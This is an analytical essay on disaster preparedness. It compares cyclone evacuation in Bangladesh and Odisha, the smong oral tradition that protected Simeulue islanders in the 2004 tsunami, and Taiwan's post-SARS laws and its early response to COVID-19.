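The programme was 19 years old and had more than 20,000 volunteers when a cyclone as severe as Bhola approached in April 1991. On the evening of 27 April, its field officers learned that a depression in the bay had become a cyclone, and volunteers began going house to house. The Storm Warning Centre issued signal 3 and then signal 4 on 28 April, and raised the warning to great danger at 10 a.m. on the 29th. The cyclone came ashore around midnight, close to a full moon, with sustained winds estimated at 260 km/h and a surge of more than 6 m on the offshore islands.

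People had about 14 hours between the great danger signal and landfall. People in the remotest villages on the island of Kutubdia had less time because they heard the warning only that afternoon. Volunteers took more than 350,000 people to 308 shelters, and 23 volunteers died on duty.

Official counts of the death toll range from 131,000 to 139,000. Chowdhury and colleagues estimated about 67,000. They recalculated the deaths on Kutubdia, arrived at 9,778 instead of the government's 19,133, and reduced the national figure in the same proportion. One island may not represent the whole coast, but an earlier survey had cut the government's figure for the 1970 cyclone by a similar share.

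Nearly three-quarters of people in the worst-hit areas had heard the warning. Paul's comparison with Cyclone Sidr used a figure of about 60%, which seems to cover only the mainland. Chakma and Hokugo (2020), in *Evacuation Behavior*, note that almost everyone on the islands of Kutubdia and Sandwip had heard the warning. The government and the Red Crescent had concentrated on the islands because earlier cyclones had done the most damage there. On the mainland, poor roads kept out the rickshaws that carried volunteers with loudspeakers. In Khankhanabad, a rural mainland district, few people heard the warning, and the death rate was the highest in the survey.

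At least three-quarters of respondents did not believe a major cyclone would hit their area. The air force and navy seem to have doubted it too, as they left aircraft and ships unsecured and lost equipment worth millions of dollars. Great danger signals had gone up about once every two years since 1980, and most people had never seen a catastrophe follow one.

Experience of earlier cyclones also misled people into staying at home. Bhola had struck in November, and autumn was known as the dangerous season. Fewer than a quarter of cyclones came in the first half of the year. In late April the ponds and marshes were dry, and many people thought the ground would absorb a surge. Kutubdia's last big cyclone, in 1960, had been much weaker.

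Haque interviewed 268 heads of household in 1992 in the city of Chittagong and on the island of Kutubdia. About half of those in the city and 71% on the island said they had taken no measures except to pray. When asked why people had stayed at home, 59% on Kutubdia mentioned fear of burglary, 36% disbelief in the warning, and 91% that the cyclone was God's will. Haque treats the last answer as fatalism, but it may also reflect how survivors made sense of the disaster a year later, or the fact that they had nowhere to go.

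Even if everyone had believed the warning and set out in time, the purpose-built shelters would have had room for only about a quarter of them. Chowdhury and colleagues counted one shelter for every 7,700 people, and each shelter was designed for up to 2,000.

### Shelters, embankments and women volunteers

*Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern, 1993) reports on a non-random survey of 1,123 people. Everyone in the survey who reached a brick or concrete building survived, while nearly 22% of those who did not reach one died. A different study found that overcrowding and suffocation caused eight deaths in shelters that night, but such deaths were rare compared with those outside.

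In 11 of the areas studied, about 75,000 people crowded into 795 schools, offices, private houses and other buildings that had not been built as shelters. Some climbed onto the roofs of concrete latrines. Nearly half the population found no shelter.

Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that a fifth more people would have died without the purpose-built shelters, and that a shelter cost about $80 for each death it prevented. The $80 figure assumes a full shelter in one of the worst-hit areas, where about 413 of every 1,000 unsheltered people died. A shelter for 2,000 people cost 2.5 million taka and would have prevented 826 deaths there (2,000 × 0.413), at about 3,000 taka each. A half-full shelter would have cost twice as much per death prevented, and one that was never hit by such a storm would have prevented none, though many shelters are also useful as schools.

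Engineers began building Bangladesh's coastal embankments in the 1960s to keep salt water off the fields. In 1991 the embankments held back the first rush of the surge, although some then collapsed. The survey of 12 of the worst-hit areas found that 10.5% of people had died. Haque cites an estimate that islands without embankments lost 40 to 50% of their people and protected islands lost 30 to 40%, which is far too high given the survey. The protected islands may still have lost a smaller share of their people, but they may also have been less exposed. Embankments can also discourage evacuation. About 10% of those who stayed at home during Cyclone Sidr said they had expected an embankment to protect them.

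Women volunteers can reach people whom male volunteers often miss. Announcements tend to go out in public places, where men are more likely to hear them, and women are less likely to own a phone. *Lived-Experience of Women's Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh* reports that many women are also expected to stay indoors, look after children and elderly relatives, and keep apart from men outside the family, which delays evacuation. Before Cyclone Komen in 2015, 69% of men but only 47% of women in Chakma and Hokugo's survey received an evacuation order. Most of the women who received one heard it from volunteers at the door. Even so, 78% of women evacuated, compared with 47% of men.

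The programme now has about 76,000 volunteers, half of them women. Women volunteers probably help other women to leave, but the ratio of female to male deaths is poor evidence of how much. The New Humanitarian links the increase in women volunteers to a fall in this ratio from 14 to 1 in 1970 to 5 to 1 in 1991 and 1 to 1 in 2020. But the household survey after the 1991 cyclone recorded 704 female and 502 male deaths, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. The programme has also had equal numbers of women and men only since 2020, so that balance cannot explain the earlier decline.

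### Cyclone Sidr

Cyclone Sidr, in 2007, was also a category 4 storm. Its official death toll was 3,406, though some sources put it at 4,234. Either figure is a tiny fraction of the 1991 toll, and the drop is often credited to better warnings and evacuation.

The survey evidence does not support such a large role for evacuation. Paul found only a small rise in evacuation since 1991, to 33% of households. The government's estimate for Sidr was higher, at 3.2 million of 8 million coastal residents, or 40%. The evacuation rate had risen modestly at most, while deaths had fallen by at least 90%.

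The formula used for Haicheng gives a rough estimate of lives saved, based on the number of deaths and the share of people who left. If nobody would have left without a warning, the Sidr evacuation saved between 1,700 and 2,800 lives. Without the evacuation, the storm would have killed about 5,000 to 7,000 people, still far fewer than died in 1991.

Those who left may have been in more danger than those who stayed. The richest households in Paul's survey were the least likely to leave (14%), partly because they had stronger houses. But even if the evacuees had faced ten times the danger of those who stayed, Sidr would have killed at most about 32,000 people without an evacuation, less than half the lowest estimate for 1991.

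The same calculation for 1991 gives about 30,000 to 61,000 lives saved. The 1991 evacuation probably saved many more lives than the celebrated evacuation for Sidr, although it is remembered as a failure because so many people stayed and died.

Much of the difference between the two death tolls came from differences between the storms. Sidr's surge did not last as long, and the storm came ashore beside the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest that absorbed much of its force. It destroyed almost a third of the forest and weakened quickly over land. The 1991 cyclone hit a more exposed coast at a full moon, when high tides are at their highest. Sidr arrived two days before a half-moon, when high tides are close to their lowest. Embankments also held back some of the water.

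The warnings for Sidr also had faults. Around midday on 14 November, officials moved people into shelters, especially in Bagerhat district, because they expected the storm within hours. When it did not come, many went home, and it struck the following night. Others stayed home because of their livestock. Among households with cattle, 27% evacuated, compared with 40% of those without. Killas, the earth mounds built to protect animals from the surge, were often away from the shelters, and some were overgrown and full of snakes.

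Bangladesh's institutions look more important in comparison with Myanmar, where Cyclone Nargis killed more than 140,000 people in May 2008. Forecasters abroad had warned of Nargis several days ahead, but *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, by Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, describes poor communication within Myanmar, delayed evacuation and little government responsibility. Myanmar had few shelters and no volunteer network like Bangladesh's. But Nargis also took a different path over a different delta, so preparation cannot explain the whole gap between the two death tolls.

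### Odisha after 1999

A cyclone killed about 10,000 people in Odisha in October 1971, but the state did not build an adequate evacuation system afterward. On 29 October 1999 a stronger storm, known as the super cyclone, hit the coast near the port of Paradip with winds of about 260 km/h and a surge of 5 to 6 m. It stayed near the coast for more than a day and killed nearly 10,000 people by the official count, most of them in one district.

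Within two months of the cyclone, the state government created a disaster authority, the first of its kind in an Indian state. As in East Pakistan, an election soon followed, and the ruling party lost it in early 2000. The cyclone was not the only issue, but the new government had seen how much harm a failed response could do. The authority built shelters, trained volunteers and rehearsed evacuations with local officials. Odisha now has more than 800 cyclone and flood shelters.

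The first major test was Cyclone Phailin, which struck near Gopalpur on 12 October 2013. Officials evacuated about a million people in Odisha, and 44 people died in the storm and the floods that followed. For Cyclone Fani, which reached the coast near Puri on 3 May 2019, the state evacuated about 1.2 million people, and 64 people died.

The government's stated aim is zero casualties, so officials must also evacuate people who are unwilling to leave. Before Phailin, the state's disaster minister said that nobody would be allowed to stay in mud or thatched houses on the coast, and police removed some people who refused to go. India's Disaster Management Act of 2005 makes it an offence to refuse an official's direction without reasonable cause, punishable by up to two years in prison if lives are lost or endangered as a result.

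Compulsory evacuation can move people who do not believe the warning, and disbelief kept many Bangladeshis at home in 1991. It works only if officials have vehicles and somewhere safe to take people, and people may become less cooperative if the storm turns away. Odisha also provides cooked meals in the shelters and has local volunteers appeal to residents, so police mostly use force only as a last resort. A target of zero deaths gives officials a reason to leave doubtful cases out of the count, such as a person who dies of a heart attack in a shelter.

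Odisha's death tolls, like Bangladesh's, do not measure the effect of evacuation alone. Phailin's surge was about 2 to 2.5 m, less than half the height of the 1999 surge, and Fani's was lower still. Even so, evacuating a million people can be worthwhile if it saves a small share of them. If only one in 500 would otherwise have died, the Phailin evacuation saved about 2,000 lives.

The institutions were also shaped by the kind of disaster that had led to their creation. Before Cyclone Titli struck in October 2018, Odisha evacuated about 300,000 people from the coast, where past disasters had led officials to expect the danger. The cyclone killed more than 70 people in the state, many of them in landslides and floods in the inland hills.

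By October 2024 mass evacuation had become routine. Odisha moved nearly 600,000 people before Cyclone Dana, and the chief minister announced that the state had met its target of zero casualties. The evacuation showed that Odisha could still move people on a large scale, but Dana's winds reached only about 110 km/h, so the result is weaker evidence of how many people would survive another super cyclone.

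### Evacuation in Bangladesh since Sidr

Surveys suggest that Bangladeshis have become more willing to evacuate. For *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters*, Alam (2026) interviewed 362 household heads aged 59 or over in 2021 and 2022 and compiled results from earlier studies.

| Cyclone | Size of survey | Share who evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | Not reported | Under 1% |
| 1991 cyclone | 2,000 households | 30.5% |
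| Sidr, 2007 | 257 households | 33% |
| Aila, 2009 | 420 respondents | 26% |
| Komen, 2015 | 100 respondents | 61% |
| Most recent severe cyclone before 2021–22 interviews | 362 respondents | 63% |

The surveys covered different places and defined evacuation differently, so the trend is only approximate. The Sidr figure is Paul's, and Alam gives 41%. In the Komen survey, some people had followed relatives or neighbours to safety without receiving an order themselves, though an official warning may have started the evacuation they joined.

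Trust in warnings also rose. In Alam's survey, 94% of respondents said they trusted warnings, and 54% said they had trusted them in 1991. The 1991 figure relies on thirty-year-old memories, and knowing how the storm ended may have changed how people remember their doubts.

The average distance to a shelter has fallen from 4 km to about 1 km, but 37% of Alam's respondents still stayed at home. For some this was a reasonable choice, because 18% of the sample lived in sturdy houses. Others feared theft, had relatives who could not walk far, or expected the shelters to be full. On the island of Maheskhali, 10 of 33 respondents had gone to a shelter and turned back because it was full. Women there and on Sandwip worried about privacy and harassment. Many people now prefer a neighbour's brick house, a mosque or a hotel to an official shelter. Alam recommends helping poor families build houses strong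 enough to protect about 40 people in an emergency.

Before Cyclone Amphan in 2020, Bangladesh evacuated about 2.4 million people and used more than 14,000 permanent and temporary shelters. The country reported 26 deaths, according to *50 years of cyclone preparedness* from ICCCAD, a climate research centre in Dhaka. Amphan had been one of the strongest storms ever seen in the Bay of Bengal, but it weakened before landfall. Alam notes that no category 4 cyclone has come ashore in Bangladesh since Sidr. The present system is much larger than the one in 1991, but it has not faced a surge comparable to that year's on the same crowded coast.

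### Why fewer people die

Haque, Hashizume and colleagues describe a hundredfold fall in deaths between 1970 and 2007, based on 500,000 deaths in 1970. With Frank and Husain's figure of 300,000, the fall is about 70- to 90-fold. Both calculations treat the change from one storm to another as a trend, although a handful of storms dominate the record. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* reports that the 1991 cyclone and Nargis together caused more than two-thirds of all cyclone deaths worldwide between 1980 and 2009. A country can therefore appear for decades to have solved the problem because no such storm has hit it.

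The comparison between 1970 and 1991 is fairer, since the two storms had similar winds and surges. Even the highest estimate of deaths in 1991 is less than half of Frank and Husain's figure for Bhola. Between the two storms, Bangladesh had gained the volunteer programme, better forecasts, more shelters and longer embankments. These measures depend on one another, since families need both a warning and somewhere safe to go. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues found no scientific evidence of how much shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns each contributed, but they write that the measures appear to have saved millions of lives. That seems far too high, because the measures would have had to prevent several more disasters on the scale of Bhola.

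Rising incomes and better schooling also helped. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), from the United Nations disaster office, credits Bangladesh's progress in education, health, sanitation and poverty reduction as well as its shelters. In the 1991 cyclone, adults who could read were less likely to die than those who could not. Literacy may have helped them understand the warnings, but they were also likely to be richer and live in stronger houses. Among Alam's respondents, the share living in brick or partly brick houses rose from 3% to 17%. Brick houses protect even people who ignore a warning, and better roads let people leave later and still reach a shelter.

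Evacuation and shelters probably saved tens of thousands of lives in 1991 and thousands during Sidr. The much larger fall in deaths between those two storms was due more to where and when Sidr struck than to these measures. High evacuation rates have surely prevented some deaths in the weaker storms since then, but nobody knows how many.

Warnings have done much less to protect homes and livelihoods. Sidr destroyed more than 500,000 homes and caused losses of $1.7 billion, about 3% of Bangladesh's national income. Amphan ruined more than 176,000 hectares of farmland. Salt water can spoil fields and drinking water long after a storm has passed. Saleemul Huq, who directed the research centre in Dhaka, said that many people who lost their homes and crops to Amphan ended up in the city's slums.

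These losses also affect whether people leave before the next storm. A family that depends on a few cows may judge losing them a greater danger than the cyclone. Newer shelters include space for animals, but one livestock keeper told Alam that evacuating was still impossible if it meant leaving the animals behind.

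## Precedent kept as common knowledge: the 2004 tsunami on Simeulue

On the morning of 26 December 2004, a magnitude 9.2 earthquake struck about 40 km from the northern tip of Simeulue, an Indonesian island west of Sumatra. The tsunami that followed killed around 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. On Simeulue, local officials attributed seven deaths to it, although nobody had sent the islanders a warning.

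The islanders have a word, smong, which Rahman, Sakurai and colleagues (2022) define as the whole sequence of earthquake, withdrawing sea and giant wave. The rule that goes with it is to run to the hills immediately if the sea recedes after a big earthquake. Families on Simeulue taught their children this lesson from the island's own disaster, rather than relying on organisations like those Bangladesh and Odisha built after theirs.

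### From 1907 to 2004

The rule arose from a tsunami on 4 January 1907. *Reassessment of the 1907 Sumatra "Tsunami Earthquake"*, by Martin, Li and colleagues, cites Dutch colonial records of at least 1,818 deaths on Simeulue. According to the islanders' tradition, up to 70% of the population died and survivors found bodies in the tops of coconut trees. Both figures can be right only if about 2,600 people lived on the island, so either the colonial count missed many of the dead or the percentage was exaggerated as the story was retold.

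For *Sustaining a Transformative Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy* (2020), Sutton, Paton and colleagues interviewed 58 islanders about how they had learned the rule, and 60% mentioned their grandmothers. Children first heard it at bedtime, in stories and lullabies. Adults heard longer versions that named dead relatives. They also heard nandong, mournful songs performed to a drum at weddings and other gatherings. One man's grandmother repeated the story every Thursday evening, when the family met to read the Koran, and he grew bored with it. After the 2004 earthquake threw him to the ground, he prayed for her forgiveness.

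Everyday events also prompt people to tell the story. In *Extending the Diffusion of Innovation Theory*, Fitriani, Bajari and colleagues (2026) heard that parents bring it up after small earthquakes, and that elders do so when gravediggers find sea snails buried inland. A 16-year-old recalled being told to climb the hill when the sea recedes and not to go down to gather fish. According to UN News (2024), people elsewhere on the Indonesian coast ran onto the exposed seabed to pick up fish in 2004, and the wave caught them.

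The age of the sung version is uncertain. *Indigenous knowledge management to enhance community resilience to tsunami risk* (Rahman, Sakurai and Munadi, 2017) includes translated verses that contain the full rule, but writers added safety messages to traditional songs after 2004. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory*, an ethnographic study based on fieldwork in 2024, includes an interview with the man who compiled the best-known verses. He said he had arranged old proverbs of unknown date into rhyming stanzas. Today's lyrics are therefore weak evidence of what people sang before the tsunami.

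The story itself is better supported. McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues (2006), in *Smong*, interviewed survivors within a year of the 2004 tsunami, and everyone they spoke to on Simeulue knew about the 1907 tsunami and what to do.

### Eight minutes at Langi

Langi, a village of about 800 people, was on the coast nearest the epicentre. McAdoo and colleagues found that a wave 10 to 15 m high had arrived there about eight minutes after the shaking stopped. It destroyed every house, but the residents had already run to high ground and nobody died. People elsewhere on the island had an average of 20 minutes before the waves arrived. Waves in the south averaged about 3 m and destroyed up to 70% of the buildings.

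Estimates of Simeulue's population range from 70,000 in PreventionWeb's *How a century old local story saved thousands of lives* (2018) to about 83,000 in *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026). McAdoo and colleagues use 78,128. They also cite a United Nations count of 35 deaths from the earthquake and tsunami together, 22 of them in the district around the capital, Sinabang, a town the sea did not flood. Even if all 35 people drowned, the tsunami killed about one islander in 2,200. A smaller tsunami in March 2005 killed nobody on the island, so the toll for the two tsunamis together is seven.

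The Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system in 2004. A system like the one in the Pacific, which uses seismic data and ocean buoys, would have needed at least ten minutes for analysis, and the wave had hit Langi by then. Where the wave took 20 minutes to arrive, at most ten would have been left to send a warning and for people to hear it, believe it and climb a hill. A warning system could have saved many people in Sri Lanka, the Maldives and East Africa, where nobody felt the earthquake and the wave took hours to arrive.

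On Simeulue, the earthquake took the place of an official message. Everyone felt it at once, and their families had taught them years earlier that an earthquake could mean a tsunami was coming, so only belief, decision and action remained of the eight links in the warning chain. If each link works 90% of the time, a chain of three links gets 73% of people to safety, compared with 43% for a chain of eight.

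People followed slightly different versions of the rule. McAdoo and colleagues describe it as running after about a minute of strong shaking, but many of the people Sutton and colleagues interviewed also mentioned the receding sea. In 2004 some young men went to look at the water and came back within a minute or two shouting "Smong!" Everyone else was already heading for the hills, so the check did not delay them. Waiting for it would have been dangerous, because the sea does not always withdraw before a tsunami.

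*Reconstructing Society Through Memory* describes a man who, before fleeing, went to the shore to see whether the story of smong was true. He had moved to the area from Nias, the next large island to the south, and had heard about smong only from neighbours. By the time he saw a large dark wave, he could not reach the hills, and he survived by climbing a coconut tree.

### How much the hills explain

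The rule was easy to follow on Simeulue because nearly everyone lives on a narrow coastal strip with steep ridges a short distance inland, as Sutton (2017) observed on a visit. Some communities had also agreed on meeting places. On one ridge in the south-east, residents had built bamboo frames ready to cover with tarpaulins, and told McAdoo and colleagues that they had done so because of smong.

But the same hills were there in 1907, when at least 1,818 people died. Escape was harder then because there were no roads and the monsoon had turned the paths to mud. Even so, people could reach safety in the hills only if they started climbing in time.

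McAdoo and colleagues also visited Jantang, on the Aceh mainland, where people had more time than at Langi.

| | Langi, Simeulue | Jantang, mainland Aceh |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 800 | About 10,000 |
| Time between the end of the shaking and the first wave | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Height above sea level | Wave of 10 to 15 m | Debris at 19 m |
| Deaths | None | Well over half the population, by some reports |

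Many people in Jantang mistook the sound of the approaching wave for gunfire. The Indonesian army and the separatist Free Aceh Movement often fought nearby, and residents usually stayed indoors when they heard shots. None of the four survivors interviewed had connected the earthquake with a possible tsunami, but four interviews are too few to show what a town of 10,000 knew. The wave may also have been more destructive there than on Simeulue. Even people who recognised the danger might have been afraid to run to the hills, where the rebels were.

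The title of McAdoo and colleagues' study credits the oral history with saving thousands of lives. If half of Langi's residents would otherwise have died, roughly the share reported at Jantang, the rule saved about 400 people there. For the total to reach thousands, most of the lives must have been saved in places with lower waves. If 3% of the other 77,000 or so islanders would have died without the rule, it saved about 2,300 more people. That death rate is plausible for waves that destroyed entire villages, but some people would have run even without the rule when they saw the sea disappear.

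Some islanders credit God for their survival, and others think the earthquake saved them by lifting the land. Meltzner puts the combined uplift from the 2004 and 2005 earthquakes at no more than about 1.5 m, which would have made little difference to a wave of 10 m. Sutton also notes that some areas that rose were among the hardest hit.

### Why the island remembered

The 1907 tsunami also struck mainland towns that the 2004 tsunami devastated. People there had their own words for a tsunami, beuna in Banda Aceh and gloro in Singkil, and both appeared in oral literature. But Rahman and colleagues found that people regarded these passages as beautiful poetry rather than advice. When people from Simeulue shouted warnings in Banda Aceh in 2004, others mocked them, according to Sutton and colleagues. The warnings meant little to people who had not grown up with the island's story.

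*What's in a name* argues that having a specific word for the hazard helped the islanders keep the memory alive. But a word alone cannot have been enough, because Banda Aceh also had a word for it. Islanders also used the word smong before 1907, apparently without any safety rule attached to it.

The head of Aceh's customary council suggested to Rahman and colleagues that armed conflict had disrupted culture on the mainland but hardly affected Simeulue. This may explain why some mainland traditions weakened, but the conflict began only in the 1970s, so mainland families had about seventy years before it to pass on a rule.

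Sutton and colleagues emphasise how the islanders taught the story. Children heard it early and often from someone they loved, always with the same advice, and they heard it again as adults in song. The storytellers also conveyed fear and urgency, sometimes by shouting at listeners to run. This convincingly explains why people remembered the advice, but Sutton and colleagues interviewed only islanders and do not explain why grandmothers in Banda Aceh did not start a similar tradition.

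The scale of the loss may help explain why the story lasted. The disaster killed a large share of a small, isolated population, and survivors lived in the hills for months. Wreckage probably stayed visible for years. Frequent earthquakes also gave people occasions to repeat the story. The Indonesian weather and earthquake agency recorded 116 around Simeulue in 2024. None of these studies compares the island with the mainland closely enough to separate these influences.

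### The earthquake of March 2005

A magnitude 8.6 earthquake struck south-east of Simeulue on the night of 28 March 2005. Sutton writes that the islanders ran to the hills again. More than 100 people died after the earthquake, but McAdoo and colleagues attribute none of the deaths to the tsunami.

This was a much weaker test of the tradition. Many people were still living in inland camps, including most residents of Labuhan Bakti, a southern village that both tsunamis hit hard. Those on the coast also had their own experience from three months earlier to guide them.

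The land rose in places during the March earthquake, which made it look as though the sea had withdrawn and not come back. People feared another wave and stayed in the hills longer than they had in December. The sign they had learned to trust misled them this time, but the mistake did little harm compared with ignoring a real tsunami.

### A tsunami without violent shaking

The islanders' story of the 1907 disaster may have left out an important detail, because over the years people seem to have remembered two earthquakes as one. Martin and colleagues compared the times in old newspapers, official reports and seismograph records, and found that two large ones had struck. The first shook the ground weakly but for a long time, and the tsunami followed it. The second came about 53 minutes later and shook Nias violently.

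The 1907 earthquake was a "tsunami earthquake", which produces a much larger wave than its shaking would suggest. A Dutch newspaper reported that the shocks that day did no damage at Sinabang. Someone waiting for violent shaking might therefore have stayed on the shore until the sea withdrew, and lost valuable time.

Martin and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the smong story for evacuation. The Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* (2020) explains that mild shaking lasting many minutes would be the best early sign of another such tsunami. Families could add this sign to the story, but they would have to teach children to notice how long an earthquake lasts as well as how strong it is.

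### Whether the tradition is fading

*Reconstructing Society Through Memory* draws on a theory that memories passed on in everyday conversation last three or four generations, or about 80 to 100 years. The 2004 tsunami came 97 years after the one in 1907, when few people who remembered the earlier one can still have been alive. It also created new witnesses, and a child who was ten in 2004 could still be telling the story in the 2070s.

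Young people are less likely to learn it in its traditional form. Pulitzer Center's *Some People on Indonesia's Simeulue Island Relied on Folklore* (2024) reports that many are not interested in speaking the local languages and prefer modern music. Teachers and older musicians now train students to perform the songs, and a local musician has recorded pop versions.

Schools may make up for some of what families no longer teach. In 2016 Rahman and colleagues found that smong had no formal place in disaster education. By 2024, according to UN News, every primary and junior high school on the island taught it. But *Nandong Smong*, by Hakim, Pabbajah and colleagues, still describes such traditions as "largely underutilized" in modern education. The researchers interviewed only six elders and two musicians, so their interviews cannot show how well the lessons work. Fitriani and colleagues found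 that students trust their teachers but feel less attached to a school lesson than to a family story.

Young islanders interviewed in 2024 often did not fully believe the story until they saw videos of the tsunami. They also check social media for an earthquake's magnitude and the chance of a tsunami, which could bring back the delay that the old rule avoided. Residents told Fitriani and colleagues that official alerts often arrive several minutes after an earthquake. In 2004, Langi had only eight minutes before the tsunami arrived.

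### Teaching the rule elsewhere

Japan offers the best evidence that schools can teach people to leave without waiting for instructions. Schools there began in 2005 to teach tsunami tendenko, the principle that everyone should flee at once on their own. When the tsunami of 11 March 2011 struck, about 2,900 schoolchildren ran to the hills without waiting for their teachers or parents, and survived. They had also learned the principle from family stories and games, so the school lessons may not fully explain their response. Sutton and colleagues note that people in other parts of Japan have ignored historic tsunami markers.

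A local tradition had more limited success in Indonesia's Mentawai Islands in 2010. Residents of Tumale used a wooden percussion instrument, the tuddukat, to warn one another, and everyone there survived. Fitriani and colleagues report that it worked less well elsewhere, where people had only five to ten minutes and had never developed the instrument as a tsunami alarm. Martin and colleagues classify the 2010 event as a tsunami earthquake, so a rule based on violent shaking might also have failed.

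Some districts outside Simeulue already teach smong in schools, and *Tsunami disaster resilience through dramatisation of local wisdom* (Aziz, Suhendro and colleagues, 2026) proposes student performances of the song as a model for other coasts. People who learn the song may still not learn to run, and only an evacuation drill or a real earthquake would test whether they have.

People who know a tsunami is coming also need somewhere to go. Padang, a large city on Sumatra's west coast, stands on low ground, and McAdoo and colleagues report that a tsunami about 10 m high struck it in 1833. On flat coasts without hills like Simeulue's, people may have to evacuate to tall buildings. In December 2024, a tsunami awareness festival in mainland Aceh included a smong poem and a drill at a purpose-built evacuation building, according to JICA, Japan's development agency.

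## Standing powers and an early trigger: Taiwan and COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, hours after reading an online post about a new disease in Wuhan, China, Taiwanese health officials began inspecting passengers on flights from the city. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed seven of Taiwan's roughly 23 million people. Unlike the families on Simeulue, who had passed down the memory of a disaster without institutions, Taiwan had written the lessons of its last epidemic into law, and officials could use the resulting powers from the first day.

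### The SARS outbreak of 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a deadly coronavirus disease, spread from southern China to more than 30 countries in 2003. Taiwan screened arriving travellers and isolated suspected patients, which seemed to work for six weeks. By 14 April it had 23 probable cases, all imported. *Control Measures for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) in Taiwan* (Twu, Chen and colleagues, 2003) reports only four people known to have caught the virus locally.

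Then a laundry worker at Ho Ping Hospital in Taipei developed diarrhoea and pneumonia but kept working. *SARS in Healthcare Facilities, Toronto and Taiwan* (McDonald, Simor and colleagues, 2004) links exposure to this worker and the hospital with at least 137 probable cases, including 45 healthcare workers. Patients transferred from Ho Ping started outbreaks in other hospitals. *SARS Outbreak, Taiwan, 2003* (Hsieh, Chen and Hsu, 2004) adds that doctors were slow to reclassify suspected cases as probable ones, and that patients with suspected SARS on the wards were a major source of infection.

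The authorities sealed more than 1,000 people inside Ho Ping. Some threw bottles with protest messages out of the windows and a few escaped, according to Braden, Dowell and colleagues (2013) in *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*. Elsewhere, hospitals set up outdoor fever clinics too late to prevent infections in their waiting rooms, and doctors and nurses quit because they feared catching the disease, according to Wang (2020) in *How Can a Democracy Effectively Respond to COVID-19*. Some travellers had also hidden their travel history to avoid quarantine.

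Taiwan's final SARS count was 346 cases, down from an early count of 668 probable cases. Sources put the deaths at either 37 or 73. Wang attributes 94% of infections to hospitals, whereas McDonald and colleagues attributed 55% of the early count to healthcare. By either figure, most of the spread was in hospitals, and border screening had not protected them.

### New rules after SARS

Taiwan's main epidemic law, the *Communicable Disease Control Act*, dates from 1944, and the government revised it after SARS. *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020) reports that central and local authorities had overlapping responsibilities in 2003. Under the current Act, only the health ministry can declare an epidemic of a new disease. With cabinet approval, it can also open a central command centre and put one person in charge of government agencies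 at every level, with help from the army if necessary. The Act therefore establishes clear ownership, in the sense used earlier, before the next disease is known.

The Act divides diseases into five categories and reserves the fifth for new ones. Once the ministry adds a disease to that category, doctors must report suspected cases and officials can order quarantine, without a vote in parliament.

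Hospitals that the ministry designates for infectious patients may not turn those patients away. All hospitals must follow infection-control rules and admit inspectors, and doctors must ask patients about recent travel. Health authorities and hospitals must hold regular drills and keep stocks of medicines and protective equipment. In 2004 the government also opened a permanent National Health Command Center, with room for 100 people, at the Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC), the national disease agency.

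### The post of 31 December

At 2 a.m. a user called "nomorepipe" posted about a SARS-like disease in Wuhan on PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board. An hour later a doctor at Taiwan CDC shared the post in a staff chat. Lo Yi-chun, the agency's deputy head, could not sleep and saw it there (Central News Agency, *How an online post forewarned Taiwan about COVID-19*, 2020). The post included a chest scan, a laboratory result and a screenshot in which Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, told colleagues about seven cases of SARS. The laboratory result had no date or official stamp, which Lo told reporters made it more believable because it suggested that a doctor had passed it on as soon as it arrived (Taipei Times, 2020).

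At 8 a.m. the agency contacted its Chinese counterpart. It also emailed the World Health Organization (WHO). That evening the Chinese agency sent an announcement from Wuhan listing 27 pneumonia cases, seven of them serious, with no obvious spread between people. WHO replied only that it had forwarded the information to experts. Taiwan started inspecting passengers the same day, assuming that the disease did spread between people.

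Taiwan and WHO later disagreed about whether the email had been a warning. Taiwanese officials had mentioned "atypical pneumonia", a common Chinese term for SARS, and patients in isolation, but they did not say that people were infecting one another. Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) argues that public health professionals could have inferred this, and that officials could not state it without a case of their own. That may be true, but a recipient could also have read the email as a request for information, which it partly was.

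The post gave Taiwan a head start of only hours, because Wuhan made its announcement the same day. Any government with flights from Wuhan could have begun similar inspections by early January.

### From inspections to travel bans

By 5 January officials had checked 747 passengers and crew on eight flights. Taiwan CDC (2020) reported that eight of these people had mild symptoms. Two had influenza, and local health officials were still following up three others. The inspections could not detect infected people who did not yet feel ill. But they required only a few staff for one or two flights a day, and the agency could have stopped them at any time if the post had turned out to be a hoax.

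Officials took more burdensome steps as the evidence grew stronger. Most of the dates below come from *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) and the list of measures published with *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020).

| Date | New evidence | Response in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | China released the virus's genome the day before | Taiwan CDC introduces a four-hour test |
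| 15 January | Two Taiwanese experts have visited Wuhan | The ministry puts the disease in category five |
| 20 January | Thailand, Japan and South Korea have imported cases | The command centre opens |
| 21 January | Taiwan confirms its first case | Wuhan goes on the highest travel alert |
| 23 January | Wuhan shuts down public transport | Taiwan bans Wuhan residents |
| 27 January | Taiwan has a handful of imported cases | Officials add travel histories to health insurance records |
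| 6 February | The virus is spreading in several countries | Taiwan bans Chinese nationals and begins mask rationing |

The first patient was a 55-year-old woman who arrived from Wuhan on 20 January and reported a fever, a cough and shortness of breath at airport screening. Officials sent her straight to hospital. Her honesty mattered because some travellers had concealed their journeys in 2003.

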